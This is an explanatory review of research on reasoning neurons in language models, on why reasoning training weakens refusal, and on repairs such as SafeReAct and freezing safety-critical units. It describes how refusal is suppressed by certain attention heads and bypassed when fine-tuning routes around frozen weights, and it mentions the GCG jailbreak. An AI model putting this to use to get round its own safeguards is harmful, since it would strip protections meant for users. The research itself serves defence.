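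Some of the damage within formal reasoning may come from tasks that are nearly the same. Nine of the 20 tasks are arithmetic, and several of these repeat the same operations in digits and in words, so the 32% average doesn't show that arithmetic and logic depend on the same neurons to that degree. Han and colleagues do report that mathematics and code tasks share substantially more neurons than mathematics and physical reasoning tasks do.

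The scoring also gives zero to a neuron that is equally active for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, even if every addition depends on it. The method therefore favours neurons that carry the details of a problem over neurons that support the general procedure. Each task requires only a short, immediate answer, so all these lists could miss a component that matters only for keeping a long derivation on track, although developers train reasoning models largely on such derivations.

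### Separating memorisation from reasoning by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, sorted directions in a model's weights by curvature rather than starting from a set of reasoning problems. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move along a direction. The loss on a single memorised passage is very sensitive to some directions, but these directions differ between passages, so they look flat when averaged over many texts. Directions that the model uses for many inputs stay curved.

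To estimate the average, they ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B. For each weight matrix W, they found the main directions v_j of the activations going in and the main directions u_i of the gradients coming back, with strengths μ_j and λ_i. The matrix is then a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

The estimated curvature of each piece is λ_i × μ_j. The edit keeps pieces in order of curvature, highest first, until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, here 60%, and deletes the rest. If the λs are 6 and 2 and the μs are 4 and 1, the four curvatures are 24, 8, 6 and 2. They add up to 40, so the first piece alone reaches 60% and the edit deletes the other three.

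Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25. These are some of the scores before and after:

| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reciting memorised training text exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| Counting objects in a list | 62.4% | 39.6% |
| GSM8K | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Trivia, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia, with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% |
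| Working out who is lying | 82.4% | 82.8% |
| True-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

After the edit, scores on the logical reasoning benchmarks highlighted in the paper were 95–106% of the originals, while mathematics scores fell to 66–74%. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model, up to 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. "Mathematical reasoning" therefore includes at least two abilities, setting up a problem and doing the arithmetic, and an edit can damage the second without damaging the first.

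General damage doesn't seem to explain the loss. Another method for removing memorised text left the model about equally good at predicting ordinary text, but its GSM8K score fell only to 61.0%. Merullo and colleagues don't know whether the model had memorised its arithmetic or calculates using narrow, precise directions.

The evidence that logic survived is more mixed. Accuracy on tracking three shuffled objects went from 34.8% to 37.2%, but guessing gives about 33%, so the model had little ability to lose. Scores on the two logic tests in the table are well above guessing, which makes them more convincing. There is also no reverse edit that damages logic and spares arithmetic, so this is only half of a double dissociation. The result does count against a simple split with knowledge in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones, because editing late layers harmed recall of facts much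 more than it harmed logic.

### What counts as a reasoning component

On this evidence, a reasoning component is best defined as one that matters more for the tested reasoning tasks than for a stated comparison task. The definition has to include the comparison because changing it can change which components count. For example, a neuron that matters for addition but only represents digits would count if the comparison were grammar, but not if it were spelling out the same sum. The comparison must also be stated for the "reasoning neurons" that researchers have found by set difference in DeepSeek-R1 models, which write out their reasoning before answering, and for a reasoning direction in a model's activations.

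None of these experiments on reasoning measured refusal, which is the comparison that matters to a developer who wants to protect it. The closest tasks are probably the two in which Han and colleagues asked models to judge moral and social norms, which may use some of the same neurons as recognising a harmful request. A direct test would remove the neurons that matter for long worked solutions and measure refusal, then remove the neurons that matter for refusal and measure the worked solutions.

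## How reasoning training weakens refusal

Two research groups have each run roughly half of a test like this, and their results seem to conflict. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, switched off neurons that matter for refusal and found that the model also got worse at mathematics. They conclude that the two abilities share neurons, so training a model to reason interferes with its refusals. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, removed weights that matter for reasoning and found that refusals came back. They conclude that the safety parts survive reasoning training, but over-active reasoning parts mask them.

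A developer would need to know which explanation is right. If training overwrites shared neurons, freezing them could preserve refusal, though the model might then learn less mathematics. If the safety parts survive but other parts override them, freezing every safety part could still leave a model that answers harmful requests.

### Training on mathematics problems

Yan and colleagues use the term "reasoning-induced misalignment" for the loss of refusal. They fine-tuned eight open models with LoRA, including four mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. They tested all eight on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and they counted a score of 3 or more as harmful, while Qi and colleagues required a 5.

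One training set was GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. As a control, Yan and colleagues kept the stories from those problems but changed the questions. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the model has to work out the total. In the control, it has to say what Natalia sold, which only requires copying a word. If the loss of refusal came from the wording of school problems, or from further training of any kind, both sets should cause it.

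They also had GPT-4o-mini edit a set of longer GSM8K solutions into two versions while trying to keep the answers correct. One version contained shortcuts, such as accepting a first idea without checking it or relying on a familiar pattern. The other had the shortcuts removed. The table gives the change in the harmful-response rate, in percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K solutions | Copying control | Longer solutions, no shortcuts | Longer solutions, shortcuts |
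| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo2-1B | +0.3 | −4.8 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| OLMoE-7x1B | −0.4 | −4.4 | −0.7 | +4.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +8.7 | −2.2 | −5.7 | +22.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.1 | −3.7 | −2.1 | +21.1 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | +5.8 | −0.6 | −6.8 | +21.3 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.0 | −5.3 | −0.7 | +5.7 |
| Mistral-7B | +11.3 | +7.2 | +0.3 | +7.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +16.6 | +13.3 | +29.2 | +36.0 |

GSM8K solutions raised the rate by 5.27 points on average, while copying lowered it by 0.05. Four models account for nearly all of the rise, and the rate changed by less than half a point in the other four. These results roughly fit Cao and colleagues' experiments, in which GSM8K training mostly left refusal intact.

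Every model had a higher harmful-response rate after training on worked solutions than after training on copying, by 3 to 11 points, which supports a role for reasoning. But the two Mistral models also became much less safe after copying, so most of their loss of safety had some other cause. The solutions were longer too, running to several steps, while the copied answers were a single short sentence. Longer answers provide more training signal, so length could also contribute to the difference.

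Yan and colleagues also conclude that harder problems do more damage, but their evidence is weak. The average rise was 0.94 points for bare arithmetic, 0.96 for MATH-500 and 4.96 for GSM8K. They rank GSM8K as the hardest of the three, although it contains elementary school problems and MATH-500 includes questions about polar coordinates. GSM8K also supplied about 7,400 problems, compared with 401 and 500 in the other sets. Even with fewer passes through GSM8K, the models saw at least six times as many examples from it, so the amount of training could explain the whole pattern.

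In seven of the eight models, training on solutions with shortcuts left the harmful-response rate higher than training on solutions without them, and five models became safer after training on the version without shortcuts. Simple competition for neurons between mathematics and refusal doesn't easily explain this, because both versions teach mathematics. How the solutions were written seems to matter more. A model that learns to act on its first idea without checking it may do the same with a harmful request.

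Refusal can also weaken without any training. Users of Qwen3 models can switch off the thinking text, the step-by-step working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Across four Qwen3 models, the harmful-response rate was 14–23% with thinking on and 7–15% with it off. In the 30-billion-parameter model, thinking nearly doubled the rate, from 7.4% to 14.1%, while accuracy on the mathematics tests rose only from 41.7% to 42.1%. The weights are the same in both modes, so overwritten neurons cannot explain this difference.

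### Neurons that serve both refusal and mathematics

To find safety-critical neurons, Yan and colleagues paired each HEx-PHI request with a version that added a sentence stating a criminal purpose. The added sentence made refusal more likely, cutting Qwen3-4B's harmful-response rate from 22.9% to 5%. They then ran both versions and the model's responses to them through the model, and picked the MLP neurons whose activations rose most from the original requests to the altered ones.

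Setting the safety-critical neurons to zero raised the harmful-response rate by 13.26% on average, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.19%. Mathematics accuracy fell by 18.19% without the safety-critical neurons and by 7.32% without the random ones.

The selected neurons therefore matter for refusal and for other tasks, but it is less clear that they have a special connection with mathematics. The method selects neurons with large increases in activation, so it may pick strongly active ones that the whole model relies on. Random neurons with similar activations would have made a fairer comparison, and a test of grammar or general knowledge would also help. Some of the selected neurons may not be specific to refusal, because the paired requests differ in whether they mention a crime. The method could therefore select a neuron that responds to mentions of money laundering.

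### The Reciprocal Activation Shift

Yan and colleagues wanted to measure whether fine-tuning turns safety neurons over to mathematics. They compare each neuron's activation before and after training, once on harmful requests and once on mathematics problems. A neuron whose activation on harmful requests falls adds this to the safety loss:

|(before − after) / after × before|

A neuron whose activation on mathematics rises adds this to the mathematics gain:

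|(after − before) / before × after|

They average each quantity over the group of neurons to get δ_safe and δ_math, then combine the two with a harmonic mean:

RAS = 2 × δ_safe × δ_math / (δ_safe + δ_math)

RAS stands for Reciprocal Activation Shift. The harmonic mean is high only if both quantities are high, and zero if either is zero.

For example, a group might contain two neurons, A and B. During training, A's activation on harmful requests falls from 4 to 2, which contributes (4 − 2) / 2 × 4 = 4 to the safety loss. B's activation on mathematics rises from 1 to 2, which contributes (2 − 1) / 1 × 2 = 2 to the mathematics gain. Nothing else changes. Averaged over both neurons, the safety loss is 2 and the mathematics gain is 1, so RAS is (2 × 2 × 1) / 3, or about 1.33.

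In this example, A lost activity on harmful requests and B gained activity on mathematics, but the score would be the same if both changes had happened in A. RAS therefore measures whether a group of neurons shifts in both ways, which is weaker than the entanglement "within individual neurons" that Yan and colleagues claim. The division can also let a few neurons dominate the score. If A's activation had fallen from 4 to 0.1 instead of to 2, its contribution would have been 156 instead of 4.

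They then checked whether RAS tracks the loss of refusal by comparing it with the change in the harmful-response rate at eight points during GSM8K training. The table gives the correlations for the four models that are not mixtures of experts. KL divergence here compares the fine-tuned model's predictions with the original's.

| Measure | OLMo2-1B | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-Mini | Mistral-7B | Average |
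| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAS, safety-critical neurons | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| RAS, random neurons | 0.68 | −0.67 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Mathematics gain alone | 0.78 | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| KL divergence | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.13 | −0.80 | 0.23 |

RAS has the best average, but it is the best measure only in Qwen3-4B. In OLMo2-1B, random neurons do almost as well as safety-critical ones, and the harmful-response rate barely changed during training, so there was little to predict. With eight points, a correlation must reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant. Two of the four models are close to that threshold, and one is far below it. The eight points also come from one training run, and many quantities correlate with one another simply because they drift steadily during training.

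The advantage is even smaller on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, where RAS averaged 0.58 and the mathematics-style gain alone averaged 0.56. There is fairly good evidence that safety-critical neurons change during reasoning training, but RAS adds little evidence that this change causes the loss of refusal.

### When the effect appears

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked how general the effect is in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. They count a case as reasoning-induced misalignment only if safety falls while reasoning holds steady or improves, which excludes models that training has damaged overall. Shu Yang worked on both papers.

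The main training set, AM-DeepSeek, contains mathematics, coding and other problems. Its responses include long thinking texts and average about 2,400 tokens. A second training set, MetaMathQA, has step-by-step solutions without marked thinking text. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition for high-school students. The table gives scores before and after training.

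| Model and training set | Harmful-response rate | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B, AM-DeepSeek | 10.0% → 20.3% | 29.7% → 28.6% | 4.2% → 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AM-DeepSeek | 13.3% → 25.3% | 33.3% → 35.7% | 10.4% → 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MetaMathQA | 10.0% → 12.7% | 29.7% → 24.8% | 4.2% → 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B, AM-DeepSeek | 12.7% → 5.0% | 28.8% → 28.8% | 11.7% → 6.3% |
| Ministral 3 3B, AM-DeepSeek | 34.0% → 30.7% | 41.5% → 19.0% | 26.3% → 2.9% |
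| Qwen2.5-14B, AM-DeepSeek, first run | 7.0% → 6.3% | 38.4% → 46.7% | 13.3% → 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AM-DeepSeek, second run | 7.0% → 4.7% | 38.4% → 44.2% | 13.3% → 23.3% |

Only the 3B and 7B Qwen models met the criterion. Gemma, Ministral and the MetaMathQA run are weak evidence about whether better reasoning reduces safety, because their reasoning got worse. The 14B runs are better counterexamples, because their accuracy on GPQA rose by 6 to 8 points and the models became slightly safer.

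Even the 3B and 7B models, the two that refused less after training, don't show a trade of safety for reasoning ability. Their reasoning scores changed little, and most of those changes were within the variation between test runs. Each result also comes from a single training run, and Cao and colleagues found that chance alone can shift harmful-response rates by more than the increases in these two models.

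Zhu and colleagues warn that these comparisons are not matched. The Gemma and Ministral runs used more than twice as many examples as the smaller Qwen runs, and the two 14B runs used different learning rates and numbers of passes through the data. They do not claim the effect is absent in other conditions. They also tested none of Yan and colleagues' eight models, so their results limit how widely the earlier finding applies but do not contradict it.

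### Removing the reasoning weights

Li, Si and colleagues studied four models that already reason well but often answer harmful requests. DeepSeek made three of them by distillation, which here means training smaller Llama and Qwen models on solutions written by its large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The fourth, OpenThinker-7B, also learned from long worked solutions.

Li, Si and colleagues first added safety reminders or examples of safe behaviour to the prompts of two distilled models, R1-8B (built on Llama) and R1-7B (built on Qwen). On the requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set, the harmful-response rate fell from 33% to 17–27% for R1-8B and from 45% to 23–34% for R1-7B, so the models had not lost all ability to refuse. Accuracy on GSM8K also fell, by 5 to 13 points, which led the researchers to suspect that activating either the ability to refuse or the ability to reason suppresses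 the other.

To test this, Li, Si and colleagues reversed Wei and colleagues' set difference. Using Wanda scores, they listed the top 40% of weights for reasoning problems, excluded any that were also in the top 30% for safe responses to AdvBench requests, and deleted the weights still on the list. This removes at least 10% of the model's weights. Both models became clearly safer on JailbreakBench and AdvBench, while deleting a random 20% of weights made little difference. Li, Si and colleagues say the method fully restored safe behaviour.

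Removing the reasoning weights did not damage refusal, but this does not show that reasoning and refusal depend on mostly different neurons. The set difference deliberately spared the highest-scoring safety weights, so the test could not show what would happen if the shared weights were removed too. Yan and colleagues' experiment has the opposite bias, because they removed every neuron that scored high for refusal, including any shared with mathematics. Both results could therefore occur in a single model if some weights serve both functions and others serve only one.

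A second problem is that the pruned models may have become safer because they became less capable. Writing a useful answer to a harmful request often takes several steps of planning, so a model that can no longer plan may score as safe without refusing. The random deletion test partly addresses this, because deleting random weights also damages a model but did not make these models safer. However, random deletion is less likely to destroy reasoning in particular. Li, Si and colleagues don't report the pruned models' reasoning scores or test whether those models still answered harmless questions sensibly. They also chose the cutoffs based on safety on JailbreakBench, one of the two test sets they then used as evidence.

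It is also unclear what the reasoning weights would be masking. Li, Si and colleagues write of a model's "original safety mechanisms", but acknowledge elsewhere that the R1 models did not start from safety-trained ones. The R1 models' refusals may instead come from examples in the distillation data. OpenThinker-7B would have been a better test because it started from a chat model that had learned to refuse, but Li, Si and colleagues ran the pruning experiment only on R1-7B and R1-8B.

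### Repairing refusal with SafeReAct

A pruned model is no use to someone who wants reasoning, so Li, Si and colleagues used it only as a guide. Their method, SafeReAct, trains small LoRA matrices so that the full model's activations on harmful requests resemble those of the pruned model. The pruned model also receives a reminder not to produce harmful content. On reasoning problems, the training keeps the activations close to those of the original reasoning model. The two losses are

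L_align = Σ ‖h_new(harmful request) − h_pruned(harmful request + reminder)‖

L_retain = Σ ‖h_new(reasoning problem) − h_original(reasoning problem)‖

Here h stands for the activations in one layer, and the sums run over every fifth layer. Training reduces the distance between the new model's activations and the pruned model's. If a layer had only two activations, with values of (3, 1) in the new model and (0, 5) in the pruned one, that distance would be √(3² + 4²), or 5.

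The balance between the losses shifts during training:

L = α × (1 − t / 2T) × L_align + α × (t / 2T) × L_retain

where t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and α is a constant. At the start, all the weight is on alignment. Halfway through, the split is 75% to 25%, and at the end it is even. The whole process takes 300 steps on one graphics processor and needs no written refusals, only harmful requests and about 1,000 reasoning examples.

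| Model | JailbreakBench | AdvBench | XSTest | GSM8K accuracy | MATH-500 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-8B | 33% → 0% | 29% → 1% | 8% → 2% | 88% → 87% | 81% → 80% |
| R1-7B | 45% → 1% | 29% → 0% | 27% → 5% | 92% → 91% | 83% → 81% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 43% → 0% | 28% → 0% | 19% → 4% | 93% → 91% | 78% → 76% |
| R1-14B | 23% → 0% | 21% → 1% | 8% → 2% | 94% → 94% | 85% → 84% |

The three columns after the model names are harmful-response rates. XSTest is probably the fairest test of the three, because the pruning cutoffs were set partly using JailbreakBench and the safety data came from AdvBench. On XSTest, the rate fell by at least two-thirds in every model, and no mathematics score fell by more than 2 points. Training instead on SafeChain, a set of 50,000 harmful requests with reasoned safe responses, left JailbreakBench rates of 7–27% and cut accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics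 test by 13 to 25 points.

The repair also worked on two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, whose harmful-response rates on JailbreakBench fell from 23% and 27% to 2% and 3%. Refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming rose only from 2–3% to 3–4%, though Li, Si and colleagues counted refusals by matching stock phrases and could have missed some that were worded differently. In a medical model, the harmful-response rate fell from 66% to 6%, while accuracy on medical questions fell from 77% to 74%. Medical training had left that model less safe than the reasoning models, so whatever suppresses refusal is probably not specific to reasoning.

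SafeReAct looks strong as a repair but is weaker as evidence for masking, because LoRA training could also teach a model to refuse from scratch. The target activations combine the effects of pruning and of the reminder, and the reported experiments don't separate them. If activations from the unpruned model with the same reminder worked equally well as targets, we could learn little about reasoning weights from the repair's success.

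### Heads that suppress refusal

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence that something overrides refusal in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*. They trained a probe to estimate from a model's activations how likely it was to refuse, then applied it at each token of the thinking text. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the estimate rose as the model worked through a harmful request and then stayed high, at about the level of better-aligned related models. It dropped sharply at the last few tokens, where fixed markers close the thinking text. Well-aligned models, including Qwen3's thinking version and a reasoning model from the Phi family, showed little or no drop.

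The same closing markers follow every thinking text, so any difference between harmful and harmless requests at that point must come from earlier tokens. Attention heads carry that information. Yin and colleagues measured how far each head's output alone pushed the probe towards or away from refusal. Most heads had little effect, but a few, scattered through the deeper layers, pushed it strongly away from refusal. Switching off 3% of heads cut the harmful-response rate to below 10%. The unmodified R1-8B and R1-7B fulfilled about a third of JailbreakBench requests.

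The probe may partly detect a harmful subject rather than refusal, because its training examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its examples of compliance came from ordinary conversations. The harmful subject appears in a model's thinking text but not in the closing markers, and that difference alone could lower the probe's score at the markers. But then the well-aligned models should have shown the same drop. The effect on the models' answers is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on what the probe measures.

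Yin and colleagues are cautious about switching heads off as a remedy because the same heads may serve other tasks, other parts of the model may compensate, and removing too many can make the output collapse. They instead fine-tuned the two models on the 700 safety examples, out of about 40,000, that showed the largest drop. JailbreakBench rates fell to 5% and 3%, compared with 2.5% and 1% after training on the full set, and scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test fell by only about 1 point. The small number of examples needed fits the idea that the models already had the ability to refuse. However, the main comparison doesn't include 700 examples chosen at random, which might have worked nearly as well.

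Suppressing heads would also limit what freezing can achieve. Most methods exclude them from the safety region because refusal improves without them, so they could still grow stronger during training even if a developer froze every part that supports refusal.

### Where a reasoning model decides

An ordinary chat model has to commit to refusing or complying at the first word of its answer. A reasoning model could decide before it starts thinking, at any point in the thinking text, or just before the answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) looked for where this decision happens in four models: R1-8B, R1-7B, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, they generated five thinking texts and five answers from each text.

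In all four models, answers to the same prompt varied substantially less within one thinking text than across all five. The variation would have been about the same if the models had decided before thinking. On a scale where 0 is refusal and 1 is full compliance, a model that always refuses after one thinking text and always complies after another has a standard deviation of 0.5 across all its answers and zero within each text. In GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation within a thinking text was 0.003, so the text almost completely determined whether the model refused.

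Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked more closely at R1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. For each model, they chose 32 prompts whose outcomes varied with the thinking text. In R1-8B, the outcome was often settled by the end of the opening sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it was settled more gradually. OpenAI had trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about safety rules in its thinking text, while R1-8B had only been trained to imitate another model's texts. That could explain the difference, but the two models also differ in size. The prompts are also not typical, because they were chosen for their mixed outcomes.

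The early decision in R1-8B is hard to reconcile with a refusal signal that lasts until the end of the thinking text. So is a result from *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which found that the signal also drops at the first generated token. The paper compared distilled R1 models with chat models from the same families, using refusal directions derived from the chat models' attention heads. While reading a harmful request, the R1 models partly matched the chat models. At the first token they generated, the gap between the R1 and chat models widened by 189% of the average signal strength for R1-8B, 100% for R1-14B and 20% for R1-7B.

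This early drop may not cause the harm. R1-8B's signal also drops on harmless requests, and the distilled models nearly always begin their thinking with a word such as "Okay", even when they go on to refuse, so part of the drop may reflect that opening. The start of the thinking text still seems a useful place to intervene. Yang and colleagues trained a single artificial token to go there, which cut R1-8B's harmful-response rate on one test from 37.3% to 2.2%. A token trained in the same way but placed before the user's request had no such benefit. The first token also increased refusals of harmless requests, from 5.2% to 11.6% in R1-8B and from 13.2% to 37.2% in R1-7B.

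The early and late drops may be two stages of one process. The start of the thinking text could steer the model towards complying while its activations still encode that the request is harmful. At the end, a few attention heads might carry the plan from the thinking text to the answer and override that signal. This would also explain why Yin and colleagues saw more refusals when they cut the thinking short. Nobody has tested this account directly, and the two groups' results may conflict partly because they measured refusal differently.

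Refusal in reasoning models also seems harder to separate from other abilities. In the chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied, a single direction in the activations controlled refusal, and removing it did little other damage. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the same kind of intervention was less reliable in their four reasoning models and typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30% of their original values.

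This makes it harder to locate a safety region in such models. In the R1 models, safe and unsafe responses began with nearly the same words, so Yang and colleagues couldn't score parts of the models by the opening words of a refusal. They located the safety heads in the related chat models instead.

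## Freezing or updating only selected parameters

A developer who has a list of a model's safety parts can freeze them and train everything else, hoping that the model will still refuse harmful requests. The developer can also do the reverse and train only the safety parts, so that making the model safer does little harm to its other abilities. A third option is to decide before training which parts will take on which function, so that no search is needed.

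All of these approaches block some of the updates that training would otherwise make. Leaving out refinements that real training adds, a weight W changes at each step as follows:

new W = W − η × m × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and m is a mask. Ordinary training uses m = 1 for every weight. Setting m to 0 for a weight freezes it.

### Freezing about 7.5% of the units

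Li and Kim froze units in three chat models and then fine-tuned the models on harmless data. In the smaller setting, they froze every unit that their scores marked as safety-critical, plus the complex units that came closest to qualifying. By their count, this was about 7.5% of the units in Llama-2-7B-Chat. In the larger setting, they froze every safety-critical and complex unit, which left only the utility-critical and redundant units to train. By subtraction, this was about 72% of the units in Llama 2 and 87% in Llama 3.

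A model that learns less from its new data will probably also lose less of its tendency to refuse. To make the comparison fair, Li and Kim gave the runs with frozen parameters twice as many passes through the data, so that their final training loss was at least as low as that of the other runs.

The table gives harmful-response rates on HEx-PHI, counting only answers that GPT-4 scored 5 out of 5 for harmfulness. Li and Kim also tested on AdvBench, but HEx-PHI is the fairer test because they used 420 of AdvBench's requests to locate the safety-critical units.

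| Model and training data | Before training | Nothing frozen | Smaller set frozen | Larger set frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 0.3% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 0.3% | 11.5% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Alpaca | 3.0% | 23.0% | 19.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Dolly | 3.0% | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
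| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Alpaca | 18.8% | 70.0% | 58.8% | 54.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 18.8% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 62.8% |

Freezing the smaller set prevented about half of the damage in Llama 2. In the other two models, it prevented at most about a quarter, and almost none when Mistral was trained on mathematics. Li and Kim argue that Mistral had little safety to preserve. That explains its high starting rate, but not why the rate rose by more than 40 points with the safety-critical units frozen.

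In Llama 2, most of the benefit came from freezing the first few percent of units. Raising the frozen share from 7.5% to 72% lowered the rate after Alpaca training only from 7.2% to 4.5%. In a separate test, the gains levelled off once Li and Kim had frozen complex units making up about 9% of the model. This suggests their ranking puts the more useful units first. Freezing also protected against attacks designed to defeat refusal. GCG, which adds an optimised string of text to a request, succeeded 33% of the time on the original model, 53% after Alpaca training and 40% after the same training with the smaller set frozen.

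Some details make the headline figure harder to interpret. Li and Kim trained for one epoch with the larger set frozen before applying the smaller setting. To save computing resources, they also froze the first 12 blocks of Llama 3, so the Llama 3 results don't show the effect of freezing a few percent of units alone. The unfrozen Llama 2 result for Alpaca is identical to the one Qi and colleagues published in 2023. Li and Kim took some of their comparison figures from that paper, so the frozen and unfrozen models may not have had the same training set-up.

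### Does it matter which units are frozen?

Freezing weights is clearly not enough by itself to protect a model's safety. Li and Kim use LoRA, which leaves all the original weights fixed, to answer the objection that some of the protection could come from simply limiting how much a model can change. After LoRA training on Alpaca, Llama 2's harmful-response rate was 25.2%, higher than the 16.1% after full fine-tuning. Two other methods that train small additions to a fixed model gave rates of 26.4% and 24.8%.

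But LoRA also adds new matrices throughout the model, and it used a different learning rate and number of epochs. Li and Kim don't report a more direct control, which would freeze a random 7.5% of units and train the rest in the same way. They compare their choice of units with those of two other freezing methods, SafeLayer and SN-Tune. SafeLayer freezes a block of consecutive layers. SN-Tune, which Yiran Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, freezes the neurons whose removal most changes a layer's output on harmful requests, except those that also matter for Wikipedia text.

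| Method, Llama 2 after Alpaca training | Share frozen | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 5.3% | 18.4% |
| SN-Tune | 0.4% | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| SN-Tune, enlarged | 6.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Li and Kim | 7.3% | 3.0% | 12.1% |
| SafeLayer | 28.1% | 3.9% | 12.1% |
| Li and Kim, enlarged | 28.1% | 2.3% | 8.2% |

The AdvBench column counts answers that contain no stock refusal phrase. The HEx-PHI column uses Llama Guard 3 as the grader, so its figures differ from those in the previous table.

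Li and Kim's units did best on both tests, but they beat SN-Tune only very slightly on HEx-PHI. Freezing 0.4% of the model lowered the rate by 5.1 points, and freezing 7.3% lowered it by 6.3. The comparison with SafeLayer is better evidence that the choice of parameters matters, because both methods froze 28.1% of them and the rates differed by about 4 points.

Li and Kim attribute SN-Tune's weaker results to how it chooses its neurons. It looks for the smallest set whose removal breaks refusal, but that set may not be enough to sustain refusal, which can also depend on other neurons. They therefore look for the largest set of units that affects refusal without much effect on utility.

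Accuracy on ten ordinary tests was about the same with and without freezing. For example, Llama 3 scored 66.9% on GSM8K after training on Dolly without freezing and 68.4% with freezing. But training on Alpaca or Dolly doesn't teach a demanding new skill, so freezing could make such skills harder to learn without affecting these scores. Li and Kim also trained on GSM8K, which would have been a better test, but they report only safety results for those runs. Their experiments therefore don't show whether a model can learn to reason better while its safety-critical units are frozen.

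### Why Wei and colleagues found that freezing fails

Wei and colleagues tried the same idea in 2024, some months before Li and Kim first posted their paper, and reached the opposite conclusion. They froze the individual weights that ranked highest for safety in Llama-2-7B-Chat and fine-tuned the model on 10, 50 or 100 Alpaca examples. The table gives the harmful-response rate on 100 AdvBench requests.

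| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing almost half the model made no difference with 50 or more examples. It helped noticeably only with 10 examples, and even with two-thirds of the weights frozen, the model fulfilled 23% of the requests.

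Li and Kim cite the contrast as evidence that their method is robust, because Wei and colleagues' freezing failed after 50 examples while theirs held up after all 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset. But Li and Kim were protecting the model against much milder damage, despite using more examples. With nothing frozen, the whole of Alpaca raised their rate on AdvBench to only 5.3%, while 50 examples raised Wei and colleagues' rate to 91%. Both groups started from the same model and counted answers without a refusal phrase.

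The difference in damage probably comes from the training settings. Qi and colleagues found that high learning rates and small batches weaken refusal more. Repeating a few examples many times might also move a model further from its original behaviour than a single pass through varied data. Wei and colleagues followed Qi and colleagues' set-up for training on small sets, but the two freezing papers don't provide a matched comparison that would show whether the settings explain the difference.

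The two experiments also froze parts of different sizes. Wei and colleagues froze scattered weights, so some of a neuron's incoming weights could be frozen while others were free to change. Li and Kim froze whole channels, including the weights on both sides. They conclude that the neuron is the "atomic functional unit" of safety. But the size of the parts may not explain the results, because the experiments also differ in how they chose the parts and how severe the training was. Running Li and Kim's method on Wei and colleagues' 50 examples would test this directly.

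Both groups call harmless fine-tuning an "attack", which can make the threat sound more hostile than it was. Neither experiment trained the model on harmful answers; they simulate a customer who fine-tunes for an ordinary purpose and weakens refusal by accident. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could keep the chosen parameters frozen for such customers, because it runs the training itself, but a person who downloads an open model's weights can unfreeze them. Freezing is therefore a precaution for someone who wants to keep the model safe, and these experiments provide little evidence of how well it would work against someone trying to remove refusal.

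### How training gets around frozen weights

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates alternative pathways that bypass the frozen weights. A simplified example shows two ways this can happen. Suppose a model refuses if a score is above 1. An early neuron responds to harmful requests with an activation of 1, and a frozen neuron doubles that activation and adds the result, 2, to the score, so the model refuses.

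Fine-tuning could make the model comply without changing the frozen neuron's weights. It could strengthen a third neuron so that it subtracts 1.5 from the score whenever the user gives an instruction, which lowers the score to 0.5. Or it could weaken the early neuron's response from 1 to 0.4, so that the frozen neuron adds only 0.8.

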